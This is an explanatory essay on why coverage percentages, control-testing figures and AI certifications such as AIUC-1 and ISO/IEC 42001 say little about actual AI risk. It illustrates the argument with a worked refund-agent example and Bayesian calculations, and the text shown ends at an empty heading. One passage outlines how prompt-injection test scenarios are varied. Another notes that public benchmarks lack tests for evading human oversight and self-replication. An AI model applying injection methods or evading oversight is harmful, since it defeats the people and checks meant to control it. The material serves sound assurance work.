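# What a percentage of controls tested can and cannot certify about AI risk

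## What a coverage percentage counts

A coverage percentage is the share of items on a list that have been tested. Software engineers have for decades measured test coverage, the share of a program that runs during testing. Companies, auditors and certification bodies now describe the safety of AI systems with similar figures, such as "95% of controls tested". The meaning of either percentage depends on what counts as tested and on which list is the denominator.

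### Controls, tests and risk

A control is a safeguard, such as a rule, review, filter or monitor, that an organisation commits to using to prevent or detect harm. Auditors call its purpose a control objective, which the American accountants' institute ties to the risks the control should reduce (AICPA, 2019).

For example, a shop might let an AI agent answer customers and pay refunds in whole dollars. To prevent large payments to people who should not get them, the shop could put a filter between the agent and the payment system. The control is the rule that the filter must escalate every refund of $100 or more to a human employee.

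Testing a control can mean several things. The *security control assessment* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, covers whether a control is implemented correctly, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome. Financial auditors distinguish design effectiveness from operating effectiveness under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing American public companies' controls over financial reporting. Design effectiveness means that a control would do its job if competent people operated it as prescribed. Operating effectiveness means that the control works as designed. The shop's filter could fail on design because $100 is a poor rule, or on operation because the software applies a good rule wrongly.

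The PCAOB also ranks tests by how strong their evidence usually is. From weakest to strongest, the auditor can ask people about a control, watch them work, inspect documents, or perform the control again. For the filter, the auditor might talk to the refunds manager, spend an afternoon watching the employee who handles escalations, read last month's log, or independently put a batch of refunds through the rule. Asking people is not enough on its own to conclude that a control works.

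What the shop wants to know about is risk. In the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Residual risk is what remains of both after the controls have done their work. Control coverage is a different kind of quantity:

control coverage = controls tested ÷ controls in scope

If the shop lists 20 controls and tests 19, its control coverage is 95%. This figure doesn't depend on probability, severity or the test results, so a control that failed its test still counts as tested.

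### Lines, branches and conditions

The core of the filter is four lines of code:

```
if amount > 100:
    escalate(refund)
else:
    pay(refund)
```

The rule covers refunds of $100 or more, but the code escalates only those greater than $100, so a refund of exactly $100 goes out with no human review. This off-by-one error is a fault, meaning a defect that can lead to a failure. *Boundary Value Test Input Generation Using Prompt Engineering with LLMs* (2025) lists off-by-one errors among the common faults at boundaries.

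Suppose the shop's engineers write a test suite of two tests. One submits a refund of $50 and checks that the filter pays it. The other submits $200 and checks that the filter escalates it. Both pass. The two coverage measures most common in industry, which Parsai and Demeyer (2021), in *Comparing Mutation Coverage Against Branch Coverage in an Industrial Setting*, define for statements and branches, are:

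line coverage = lines that run at least once ÷ all lines

branch coverage = decision outcomes that occur at least once ÷ all decision outcomes

Together the two tests run every line, and the single decision comes out once as yes and once as no, so both coverage figures are 100%. Testers call a suite that reaches 100% on a criterion "adequate", and this suite is adequate even though the fault is still in the code.

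Avionics engineers use a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain it for the most critical class of airborne software, where the guidance document DO-178B requires it in full. A condition is a single yes/no question inside a decision. Besides seeing every condition and every decision come out both ways, and every entry and exit point of the program in use, the tester must show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself. That last requirement gives the percentage:

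MC/DC = conditions that the tests show to change a decision alone ÷ all conditions

Branch coverage and MC/DC differ once a decision has more than one condition. Suppose the filter escalates a refund if the amount is over $100 *or* the customer's account is less than a week old. Testing refunds of $50 and $200, both from old accounts, gives 100% branch coverage. But neither test uses a new account, so both would pass even if a programmer had left that condition out. MC/DC is 50%, and a third test, $50 from a new account, brings it to 100%. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. For 36 conditions, that is a minimum of 37 tests, compared with about 69 billion for every combination, which would take about 22 years at 100 tests a second.

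The original filter has only one condition, so the tests at 50 and 200 already satisfy MC/DC. In their tutorial, Hayhurst and colleagues work through nearly the same case. Given a requirement to test whether x is at most 5,000, tests at −30,000 and 30,000 achieve full MC/DC, but both would still pass if the programmer had typed 500 instead. They recommend testing slightly below the boundary, on it and slightly above it. For the shop, that means testing 99, 100 and 101. The test at 100 fails and exposes the fault, but it doesn't raise any of the three coverage figures because they were already at 100%.

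### Planted faults

Mutation testing measures detection more directly. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and runs the test suite on every copy. These copies are mutants. If some test fails, the suite has "killed" the mutant, and if all tests pass, the mutant has survived. Some mutants behave exactly like the original on every possible input. Testers call those equivalent and leave them out, because no test could kill them:

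mutation score = mutants killed ÷ non-equivalent mutants

One standard kind of change replaces one comparison with another. The filter's "greater than" has five alternatives, and the tests at $50 and $200 catch four of them. "Less than", "at most" and "not equal to" would each escalate the $50 refund, and "equal to" would pay out the $200 one. The fifth, "at least", passes both tests. The mutation score is therefore 80%, even though the suite has 100% line coverage, branch coverage and MC/DC.

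A mutant normally adds a fault, but the surviving one removes a fault and is the correct program. The tool can't detect this. Its report shows only that two versions of the filter pass the same tests, although they treat a $100 refund differently. An engineer who reads the report has to check the rule to find out which version is right, and this leads to the missing test.

Once the engineer corrects the code to "at least 100", tests at 50, 100 and 200 kill all five alternatives. A tool that also alters numbers would produce "at least 99", which survives until somebody adds a test at 99. It might also produce "greater than 99", which is equivalent to the correct rule for whole dollars. The score depends on which changes the tool makes and on who decides which survivors are equivalent.

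That second decision can change the score a lot. No program can identify every equivalent mutant, and inspecting survivors by hand is slow. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, assumed that any mutant the developers' whole test suite failed to kill was equivalent. This removed 35% of the mutants in Apache POI and 0.4% of those in another program. They acknowledge that this overestimates the number of equivalent mutants, but it is reasonable for comparing parts of a suite with the whole. Applied to the shop's two tests, however, it would exclude the one informative mutant and give a score of 100%.

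### Tests that check nothing

Each of the shop's tests has an input and a check on the result. Whatever decides whether a result is right is called the oracle. If we deleted both checks and kept the inputs, every line would still run and the decision would still come out both ways, but no test could fail unless the program crashed.

| Measure | Tests at 50 and 200 | Same tests, checks deleted |
|---|---|---|
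| Line coverage | 100% | 100% |
| Branch coverage | 100% | 100% |
| MC/DC, as a tool would measure it | 100% | 100% |
| Mutation score (five comparison mutants) | 80% | 0% |

Under the official clarification of the avionics rules that Hayhurst and colleagues quote, code counts as exercised only if someone has also compared its behaviour with the requirements. The coverage percentage itself doesn't show whether anyone made that comparison.

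Real test suites have the same weakness in milder forms. In *Mind the Gap*, Jain, Kalburgi and colleagues (2023) compared the tests for transaction checking in two cryptocurrencies. Bitcoin Core's tests covered 98.7% of the statements and killed 75.85% of the mutants, while Algorand's covered 90% and killed 99.7%, so the two measures rank the projects in opposite orders. In a separate set of Java projects, they examined by hand 26 files with coverage above 80% and a mutation score below 20%. At least 12 clearly lacked several checks, and 7 more lacked one particular kind. The other 7 were false alarms caused by changes to things like log messages.

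Schuler and Zeller (2011), in *Assessing Oracle Quality with Checked Coverage*, proposed counting only statements whose results influence a check. According to *Silent Success* (2026), their opening example has 83% statement coverage and 0% checked coverage. But influencing a check is also too generous a standard. Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026), in *Covered Is Not Checked*, took the branch outcomes that the tests of eleven Java projects covered, forced each decision to go the other way, and looked for a failing test. No test failed for 18% of the covered outcomes. Missing checks explain only some of these cases. In a sample of 22, half needed a new input, as the refund filter does at 100, and in about a third the forced change did not affect the program's results.

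### Faults with no line of their own

A customer who wants $240 back without human review can ask for three refunds of $80. The corrected filter pays all three, as its rule requires. The shop loses the money even though every coverage figure is 100% and the tests kill all five comparison mutants.

This is a fault of omission, and a test can't cover an item that is missing. Marick's *Faults of Omission* (2000) distinguishes omissions in the code, in the design and in the requirements. *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (Google Testing Blog, 2008) gives an example of an omission in the code. A function can return "fatal error", "recoverable error" or "success", but the program handles only the first and the last. Tests that produce those two results reach 100% coverage, so the test that would expose the bug adds no coverage and looks redundant. A tester who works from the requirements can still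 find that bug. The split refund is harder to find because the requirement doesn't cover it. In the auditors' terms, the control operates effectively but its design is deficient.

Heartbleed, the 2014 security hole in the encryption library OpenSSL, shows how much damage such an omission can do. The library returned as many bytes of its memory as a remote computer's request specified, without checking that the request contained that much data. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014) observe in *Coverage and Its Discontents* that tests could run all the surrounding code any number of times without exposing the fault. They also examined the output of a widely used mutation tool and found no mutant that would have led a tester to the fault.

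### Four open questions

Groce and colleagues point out that people measure coverage because they hope to learn whether their tests would catch enough of the bugs. People may hope to learn the same from a percentage of controls tested, but they would also need to know what is on the list, what counted as a test, how often such a test finds a fault when one exists, and how much harm each item guards against.

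A coverage percentage depends on which controls are listed, so it can change even when the filter and the agent stay the same. The shop that has tested 19 of its 20 controls can reach 100% by declaring the last one out of scope. If a reviewer points out five controls that should also be on the list, such as a daily limit per customer that would stop split refunds, the same 19 tests cover 76% of it.

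Suppose 12 of the 19 controls were tested only by talking to managers. Then only seven, 35% of the full list, were tested by anything stronger. NIST's announcement of its draft assessment guide, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), warns that control assessments "are not about checklists, simple pass/fail results". Tests can also be counted loosely in software. *Silent Success* describes work by Sun and colleagues on configuration settings, in which a test covers a setting if it uses the setting's value. Their generated tests covered 100% of the settings they sampled, but 61.3% of the wrong settings that escaped detection did so because nothing exposed their effects.

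Even a proper test has a detection rate, the probability that it reveals a fault which is present. The original filter fails only at $100. A single test at a random whole-dollar amount from $1 to $200 has a 1 in 200 chance of revealing the fault, while a test at $100 is certain to reveal it. Either test counts as one control tested in the coverage percentage, although the chance that a fault remains afterwards depends heavily on which test was run.

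Control coverage also doesn't reflect how much harm a control's failure could cause. It gives the refund filter the same weight as a rule about the wording of apology emails, so the untested 5% could account for most of the shop's risk or almost none of it. The PCAOB, by contrast, tells auditors to concentrate on the areas of highest risk, to skip redundant controls in most cases, and to judge a deficiency by how likely a misstatement is and how large it could be. A careful audit may therefore test a modest share of a company's controls and still support its conclusion.

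### Where code and controls differ

The comparison between code and controls is weakest at the denominator. A program's branches exist whether or not anyone has thought about them, and a machine can list them all. Rahman and colleagues' scanner found 51,382 branch outcomes in their eleven projects. The count still depends on conventions. Their scanner skips some kinds of jump, and Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests that run every source statement might run 75% or less of the compiled machine instructions. But two engineers who run the same tool on the same program get the same list.

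People have to write the list of a company's controls, because nobody can scan a company for them. They decide whether a review by two employees is one control or two, and they forget some controls. An engineer who wants to remove an untested line of code from the denominator has to delete it or instruct the coverage tool to skip it, and either change leaves a trace in the project's files. A manager, however, can drop a control from scope without changing the system.

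Requirements coverage, the share of written requirements that have tests, is a closer software analogy because people write requirements, as they do controls. Hayhurst and colleagues warn that full requirements coverage need not mean thorough testing, because the requirements may be incomplete or too coarse. Avionics engineers partly address this by testing against the requirements first and then measuring which code those tests ran. Code that the tests did not run points to a missing requirement or an unintended function. A list of controls usually has no second, machine-generated list to check it against.

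Controls that rely on people can also change in ways that code does not. An unchanged filter will treat a $200 refund tomorrow as it did today, but the employee who reviews escalations may be new, tired or on holiday. Auditors therefore test operating effectiveness over a period, because a single test in March is weak evidence about whether a control works in December.

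## What AI frameworks and certificates report

Published statements about AI governance use at least five different percentages, which are shares of risks, controls or whole AI systems. They look alike in a sales brochure, so readers can easily confuse them.

### Five percentages

Suppose the shop with the refund agent writes an AI policy that mentions 9 of the 10 risks on a public list. The shop has adopted 20 of the 25 controls that a framework recommends. It has tested 19 of those 20, and 17 passed. Its register lists three AI systems, but its staff use four, because someone in marketing signed up for a writing tool without reporting it.

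| Percentage | What it divides | The shop's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Risks mentioned | risks named in the policy ÷ risks on a chosen list | 9 of 10, or 90% |
| Controls adopted | controls in place ÷ controls a framework recommends | 20 of 25, or 80% |
| Controls tested | controls tested ÷ controls in scope | 19 of 20, or 95% |
| Controls passed | controls that passed ÷ controls tested | 17 of 19, or 89% |
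| Systems inventoried | AI systems on the register ÷ AI systems in use | 3 of 4, or 75% |

All five figures are accurate, and the shop would probably advertise the 95%. A customer couldn't tell from that figure that two of the tested controls failed, or that the 17 that passed are only 68% of the controls the framework recommends.

The share of systems inventoried is the hardest to calculate. Until somebody finds the writing tool, the shop will believe its register is 100% complete, and nobody will test a system that isn't on it. The share of risks mentioned is the easiest to raise, because the shop can bring it to 100% by adding one sentence to its policy.

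### The list behind AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup that launched publicly in July 2025, publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser says the standard is meant to be a "SOC 2 for AI agents". SOC 2 is a widely used report in which an outside auditor assesses a service company's controls.

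AIUC's July 2026 list has 51 requirements in force, in six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. The list is attached to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a filing with the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The requirements contain about 180 specific items that a company either "should" or "may" do, and just over a third are "may" items. Zeltser counts "50+ controls", using "controls" for what AIUC calls requirements. A company that has done four of the five items under one requirement might report 80% for it if it counts items. If it counts whole requirements, it might report 100% when the missing item is a "may" and 0% when it is a "should".

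The filing also describes some whole requirements as optional, such as those to flag high-risk outputs for human review, to let users intervene in real time, and to run a quality management system. A company could therefore meet every mandatory requirement without giving users a way to pause the agent. Some requirements apply only to certain kinds of agent, and AIUC decides which ones apply based on the agent's capabilities, architecture and setting. The list of requirements changes every quarter. In early 2026 AIUC merged two requirements into others, which lowered the count by two but kept their content.

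AIUC's worked example is an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. AIUC would expect evidence that includes a list of approved tools, limits on rates or transactions, and records of the agent's actions. An assessor would then try to make the agent do something it shouldn't. Human approval of sensitive actions, which the shop's $100 filter provides, is a supplemental control that a company can leave out. The transaction limits would stop split refunds only if the shop set them per customer rather than per payment.

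### What counts as a test

Six of the 51 requirements call for outside tests of how the agent behaves. The tests cover adversarial attacks, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, customer-defined risks, hallucinations, and tool use, and the company must repeat them at least every three months. They also exercise other safeguards on the list. For example, an attempt to obtain a forbidden refund tests the restrictions on payment tools. But it gives no information about a data retention policy or a plan for telling customers about a breach, which auditors have to judge from documents and records.

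Evidence can be thin where the potential harm is greatest. For misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the only "should" item is the underlying model developer's own test results, while monitoring the agent for such misuse is a "may" item. Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains, and advises buyers to check the specific tests behind them.

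Certificate holders tend to advertise the number of tests. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, reports that its agents underwent 5,835 technical tests across 14 risk categories. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by the security testing company Mindgard, cautions that the "5,000+ scenarios" in AIUC's library are not that many separate techniques. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. A tester can type the same attack directly, plant it in a document the agent retrieves, or translate it into another language, and count a new scenario each time. A figure such as 5,835 is therefore closer to the size of a test suite than to a measure of coverage, which can't be calculated as a percentage because there is no complete list of possible attacks.

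The coding company Cursor makes a stronger claim because it gives a result. Moras reports in *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability* that the company's agents passed the requirements after two rounds of testing and several thousand scenarios. The testers used "a representative enterprise configuration", but customers can write their own rules and checks for the agents, so a customer with an unusual setup may have a combination that nobody tested. Moras adds that Cursor gives customers the scope and detailed results separately, and a careful buyer would need to read them.

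A certified company's pass rate is also less informative than it looks. *What is AIUC-1* (Sigman, 2026) describes the usual process from the perspective of Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited. AIUC looks for gaps, helps the company close them, and runs the technical tests before the audit. The whole process usually takes four to eight weeks. Fixing faults before certification is good for customers, but it means that nearly every certificate holder will have passed nearly everything by the end. A buyer would learn more about how well the company catches its own mistakes from the first round of results, before anyone helped.

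Testing also has no obvious stopping point. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host mentioned research in which human attackers eventually got past every defence they faced. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist replied that when to stop is a judgment call that depends on how much assurance customers want and will pay for. The quarterly retests help with new attacks, but Mindgard points out that AIUC has published no procedure for what happens to a certificate when an agent fails a retest.

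### Who sets the scope, tests and insures

The company that wants the certificate pays for the certification and picks the auditor. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so, as Zeltser notes, the company also decides which of its products count as agents and which one to submit. Sigman writes that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest. That is sensible, but a company with ten agents can truthfully call itself certified when an auditor has examined only one.

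AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates, while the auditors assess the company's controls. Schellman stresses that it acts only as an independent assessor and doesn't advise the companies it audits. According to Sigman, however, AIUC helps companies close the gaps and then tests the result.

AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents. Kvist told Fortune (2025) that companies whose agents pass the audit could get better terms, just as drivers get better car insurance rates for having airbags. Critics see a conflict of interest. Zeltser considers credit rating agencies the closest precedent. The companies they rated also paid them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He also cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who has argued that AIUC's combined roles create a conflict at every step.

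The founders answered this objection on The Cognitive Revolution, whose host had invested in the company. Kvist argued that rating agencies lost nothing directly when their ratings proved wrong, whereas insurance gives AIUC "skin in the game". Co-founder Rajiv Dattani said AIUC would be a managing general agent, a business that designs and sells policies while established insurers carry the risk. The insurers would tie AIUC's pay to their profit on the policies, so large losses would leave it with little or nothing. Kvist added that insurers would then drop the company and put it out of business. He said this approach had worked for the UL safety mark on electrical goods, which came out of a laboratory that insurers funded.

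The reply is fairly convincing for common, insured losses. If lax testing let through agents that paid wrong refunds every week, the claims would arrive within a year and AIUC would suffer. It is less convincing for rare disasters, because AIUC could collect fees for many years before one happened. It also doesn't cover companies that buy the certificate without the insurance, or harm to people who have no claim under the policy. And the insurer risks its capital, while AIUC risks only income, which Mindgard describes as commission from a partner's business, possibly including a part that depends on results. The usual case for involving insurers rests on their capital. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory liability insurance because it would put insurers' own money behind the risk assessment. By that reasoning, the insurers behind AIUC's policies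 have a stronger motive than AIUC to find out if the tests work.

### What issuers claim and what buyers may infer

In a filing to regulators, AIUC says that certification "ordinarily indicates conformity with specified criteria" and should not imply a guarantee of safety. It adds that a supplier's certificates don't show that a bank has configured and controlled the product properly in its own systems, so the bank still has to check its particular use. AIUC also warns that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence".

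Marketing to customers is less cautious. BSI, the British standards body, describes the certification as credible, independent evidence that supports confidence in AI agents, though BSI audits only the operational controls. ElevenLabs compares AIUC-1 to the standards for payment systems and cloud services, which, it argues, allowed businesses to use those services "without extensive one-off vetting". This seems to conflict with AIUC's advice to banks, and a buyer who reads only the ElevenLabs page might skip the check that AIUC recommends.

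If a company met 100% of the applicable requirements, a buyer could conclude that an auditor found acceptable evidence for each one and that one version of the agent passed AIUC's tests at the time. That is considerably more useful than a vendor's own word. It doesn't give the probability that the agent will cause harm in the buyer's business, which also depends on what the buyer connects the agent to.

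### ISO/IEC 42001 and the people who certify it

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation governs its AI. According to Sigman, the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate concerns the whole organisation, while the AIUC-1 certificate concerns a particular agent. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation states which of the standard's controls apply to it, although the auditor can challenge what it leaves out. The organisation therefore helps decide how many controls count towards the total when a percentage tested is calculated.

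The shop could hold this certificate while its filter still paid out $100 refunds with no human review. The auditor would mainly check that the shop has a procedure for assessing such systems, that someone is responsible for it, and that staff follow it. A good procedure makes it more likely that someone will eventually test the filter at exactly $100. But full conformity shows only that the management system meets the standard. Mindgard makes the same point when it contrasts certifying an organisational process with testing an agent.

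A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, meant to make them competent, consistent and reliable. Outside organizations also accredit these bodies. BSI, for example, lists accreditation from three of them for its ISO/IEC 42001 work, whereas AIUC accredits the auditors for its own standard. Outside accreditation reduces the chance that a certificate depends on which firm the company hired, but it doesn't add any tests of the AI.

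### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit security association, publishes a catalogue of controls called the AI Controls Matrix, which it updated to version 1.1 in mid-2026. The Alliance's auditing guidelines give steps for checking each control, with separate guidelines for companies that make models, companies that build applications on them, and companies that use AI. A complete score for a model's maker therefore does not show how well the application's builder or the final customer has done.

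In many of the steps, the auditor examines documents and confirms that some other assessment took place. For example, for AI customers' control on independent assessments, the Cloud Security Alliance tells the auditor to read the organisation's policies on scheduling these assessments, check that it keeps an up-to-date list of relevant standards, confirm that the people who run the AI don't control the assessment process, and make sure that an assessment happens at least once a year. An auditor could do all this well without ever trying the AI system.

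The Cloud Security Alliance goes further in its guidelines for application providers. It asks auditors to verify the results of earlier assessments, including the supporting tests of functionality, performance and security, and to check that significant changes lead to new assessments. But the auditor is still checking that somebody tested the product, which on the PCAOB's scale is only inspection of documents.

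Auditors are also advised to use professional judgment and adapt the procedures as the technology changes. This is reasonable because a rigid script would soon be out of date, but it makes percentages hard to compare. One auditor might sample a hundred logged decisions while another only reads the policy. A figure of 100% would show that an auditor looked at some evidence for every control in scope.

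### Scores for written commitments

Scorecards usually compare companies' promises and practices with the scorers' own list. One of the simplest is a self-assessment on Mindgard's website, with one question for each of AIUC-1's six domains and a score out of six. Mindgard calls it an informal check, not a certification. A single question covers all ten security requirements, so a company could score 6 out of 6 and still have most of the work left to do.

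*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the documents that twelve AI companies have published on how they would manage catastrophic risks, usually called frontier safety frameworks. It uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, it gives a score, supporting quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement. Outsiders can therefore dispute a particular judgment, which they couldn't do if they had only a total score.

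Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a hypothetical company matching the best score on every criterion would score 54%. Its lead over the median was largest in governance, where it would score 75% against 20%. In risk analysis and evaluation it would score 39% against a median of 17%, so even the best existing practice was far from the researchers' ideal.

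Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified, and controls for those risks would be missing from the denominator of a percentage of controls tested. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, partly because thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable". Without a stated tolerance, a company has nothing to compare its residual risk with, however many controls pass their tests.

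Anthropic's score of 34% reflects which commitments its framework contains, not how much of its risk the company has dealt with. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed the presence of commitments and not their quality, and that written commitments may not match what a company does. A company whose framework contained every commitment on the researchers' list would score 100% even if it broke some of them, while a company with good practices and a short document would score badly.

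The law may also affect what companies write in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A precise promise raises a company's score, but it is also easier to prove broken. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer "may consider" to "will". The researchers found phrases like "may consider" in most of the frameworks, even for decisions as important as pausing development.

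The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, uses a different list. It has 33 indicators in six domains and covers company practices beyond the frameworks, so a company's percentage on it can't be compared with its percentage on the other list.

### Risks without a benchmark

Scores for commitments do not show whether anyone can test for the risks in question. The EU has a code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI models can sign to help show compliance with the AI Act. In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), Prandi and colleagues studied how far existing benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models, cover the risks that concern the EU. They used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks into the EU's categories of model capabilities and tendencies, and validated its judgments.

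None of the nearly 200,000 questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, the capabilities most closely connected with losing control of an AI system. Adding another 200,000 questions of the same kinds would still have left out all three. The researchers found these omissions because they had a separate list to compare the questions with.

The result applies to public benchmarks in 2025. A developer may well run private tests for self-replication, and the researchers concluded only that public benchmarks are insufficient "on their own" for compliance. If every category had questions, coverage would be 100%. This would show that some public test exists for each risk, but not that any model had passed, or that answers to benchmark questions predict what a model does with access to real systems.

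*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) organises models' benchmark results by type of systemic risk. Users of the dashboard can see which benchmarks lie behind each score and change how it combines them. The method of combining results can matter as much as the results themselves. If a model scores 90% on one safety benchmark and 40% on another in the same category, the average is 65%, but someone who expects an attacker to look for the weakest point might prefer to report 40%. The paper also warns that models may have been trained on public benchmark questions, in which case a high score may partly reflect memory.

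## What coverage can prove in theory

Even if a company's list of controls is complete and its auditors test honestly, a reader can conclude very little from the coverage percentage alone. To estimate risk from it, the reader needs several other numbers, and probability theory shows which ones.

### Known gaps and possible faults

If a company has tested 95 of its 100 controls, it has no test evidence about the other five. This is useful to know because someone can then test them. Coverage proves less about the 95, since even a pass shows only that a control worked when it was tested.

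How much one passed test proves depends on the control. If the shop's refund filter passes a test at $200, it will handle $200 refunds the same way until somebody changes the code. An AI agent can respond differently to the same message on two occasions, so one pass may not prove that it would pass the same test again.

Full coverage rules out one kind of fault, provided somebody checks the results. If a line of code goes wrong every time it runs, a test suite that runs every line will expose it. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a category of inputs "homogeneous" if the program succeeds on all of them or fails on all of them. When every category is homogeneous, one test per category is enough. The original filter escalated only refunds greater than $100. Its escalating branch is homogeneous because it correctly handles every amount it receives.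 The branch that pays receives every amount from $1 to $100 and gets 99 of them right, so a single test there will probably miss the fault.

A finer division of the inputs would solve this, and Hamlet and Taylor prove that a perfect one exists, but they describe it as "in principle perfect but perfectly useless for testing". It sorts inputs by both what the program does and what it should do. For the filter, one category is "refunds that it pays but should escalate", which contains only the $100 refund. A test from that category would certainly expose the fault, but anyone who knew the category wasn't empty would already have found the fault.

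### Stricter criteria

One coverage criterion subsumes another if every test suite that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. For example, MC/DC subsumes branch coverage. Frankl and Weyuker (1993) showed in *A formal analysis of the fault-detecting ability of testing methods* that subsumption doesn't guarantee that the stricter criterion is better at finding faults.

The refund filter shows how this can happen. Suppose a loose rule requires one test at any whole-dollar amount from $1 to $200, and a strict rule requires one test below $100 and another above it. Any suite that satisfies the strict rule also satisfies the loose one. But a tester who follows the loose rule and picks an amount at random has a 1 in 200 chance of exposing the fault, while a tester who follows the strict rule runs twice as many tests and can't expose it, because neither test is at exactly $100.

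Adding tests to an existing suite can't make it worse. But when two testers choose their suites separately, a stricter rule can steer one of them away from the inputs that fail. Frankl and Weyuker's result doesn't mean that strict criteria usually do worse, and experiments are needed to find out how they perform on real programs.

### Testing by categories

A list of controls divides a company's safety work into categories, and an auditor typically tries a few cases in each. Hamlet and Taylor asked how much this helps, compared with ignoring the categories and testing at random. If a program fails on a share θ of the inputs it meets in ordinary use, the chance that n random tests reveal at least one failure is:

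1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

When tests are divided into categories, each category i has its own failure rate θᵢ and number of tests nᵢ. The chance of finding no failures is the product of (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ over all categories, and the chance of finding at least one is one minus that product.

Hamlet and Taylor compared testing by category with random testing on simulated programs, starting from a model that Duran and Ntafos had published. One case had 25 categories with one test in each. Each category had a 2% chance of failing almost always and otherwise failed less than 5% of the time. Testing by category found a failure in 75% of runs, and the same number of random tests found one in 66%. When they varied the number of categories, the number of tests and the failure rates, random testing was always at least 80% as effective as testing by category. Duran and Ntafos had found that 32 random tests would match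 25 tests by category, so a tester could make up the difference with a few more random tests.

Categories helped more when they singled out places where failures were likely but ordinary inputs were rare. In one such model, the figures were 71% and 48%. Hamlet and Taylor therefore proposed "suspicion testing", which puts extra tests on code by the least experienced programmer, code with a history of failure, or code its designer feels uneasy about. An auditor could do the same with controls. They also think categories are the only way to look for rare catastrophic failures, because random tests would almost never find one.

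Dividing the work into categories is a good way to decide where to look, but a much weaker basis for confidence once the tests have passed. According to Hamlet and Taylor, one clean test in each of 100 categories gives high confidence only that the program fails less than about 1 time in 25. A company could therefore report 100% coverage and still have a 4% failure rate. Hamlet and Taylor especially distrust haphazard collections of tests that someone has extended to reach a coverage target without seeing any failures. Tests that have already led to repairs are also poor evidence, because the faults they detect have been fixed. This applies to companies that close their gaps with a certifier's help before the final audit.

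These results come from models, and Hamlet and Taylor say empirical studies would have to validate the assumptions. The warning about confidence depends less on the models' details, because it follows mostly from 100 being a small number.

### The value of a pass

Suppose a company has tested 95 of its 100 controls, and all 95 passed. Before testing, each control had a 10% chance of containing a fault. A sound control always passes its test. The example still needs a detection rate for the tests.

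It helps to imagine 1,000 such controls, of which 100 are faulty. With a detection rate of 90%, the tests catch 90 of the faulty ones and miss 10. Those 10 pass along with the 900 sound controls, so 10 of the 910 passes, or 1.1%, are faulty. With a detection rate of 30%, the tests miss 70, and 70 of the 970 passes, or 7.2%, are faulty. In general, for a prior chance p and a detection rate d:

chance of a fault after a pass = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

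Multiplying by 95 and adding half a faulty control for the five that nobody tested gives the expected total.

| Detection rate | Chance of a fault after a pass | Expected faults in 95 tested controls | Expected faults in 5 untested controls | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 95% |
| 30% | 7.2% | 6.9 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 95% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 95% |
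| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 95% |

The top row shows a company whose tests are worthless, for instance because nobody checks the results. Its coverage is the same as in every other row, but it has as many faulty controls as it would have had without testing. If a company with an expected 7.4 faulty controls tested its last five controls just as weakly as the rest, its coverage would rise to 100%, but the expected number would fall only to 7.2. Better tests of the same 95 controls would reduce it to 1.5.

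The perfect score is also suspicious. If the tests caught 90% of faults, the chance of all 95 controls passing would be about 1 in 7,800. With a 30% detection rate, it would be about 1 in 18. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely should now think the lower one about 430 times as likely as the higher. The score could also have an innocent explanation, because the controls may be much better than the 10% figure implies, or the company may have repaired whatever failed in an earlier round. If all the repairs worked, the expected totals of remaining faults would be 1.45 and 7.15, nearly the same as before. But a reader who sees only "95 tested, 95 passed" can't tell which explanation is right.

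The detection rate is hard to know in practice. Experiments with planted faults give an estimate for software, but most companies would have to guess the rate for a control that consists of an employee reading a form.

### Weighting by harm

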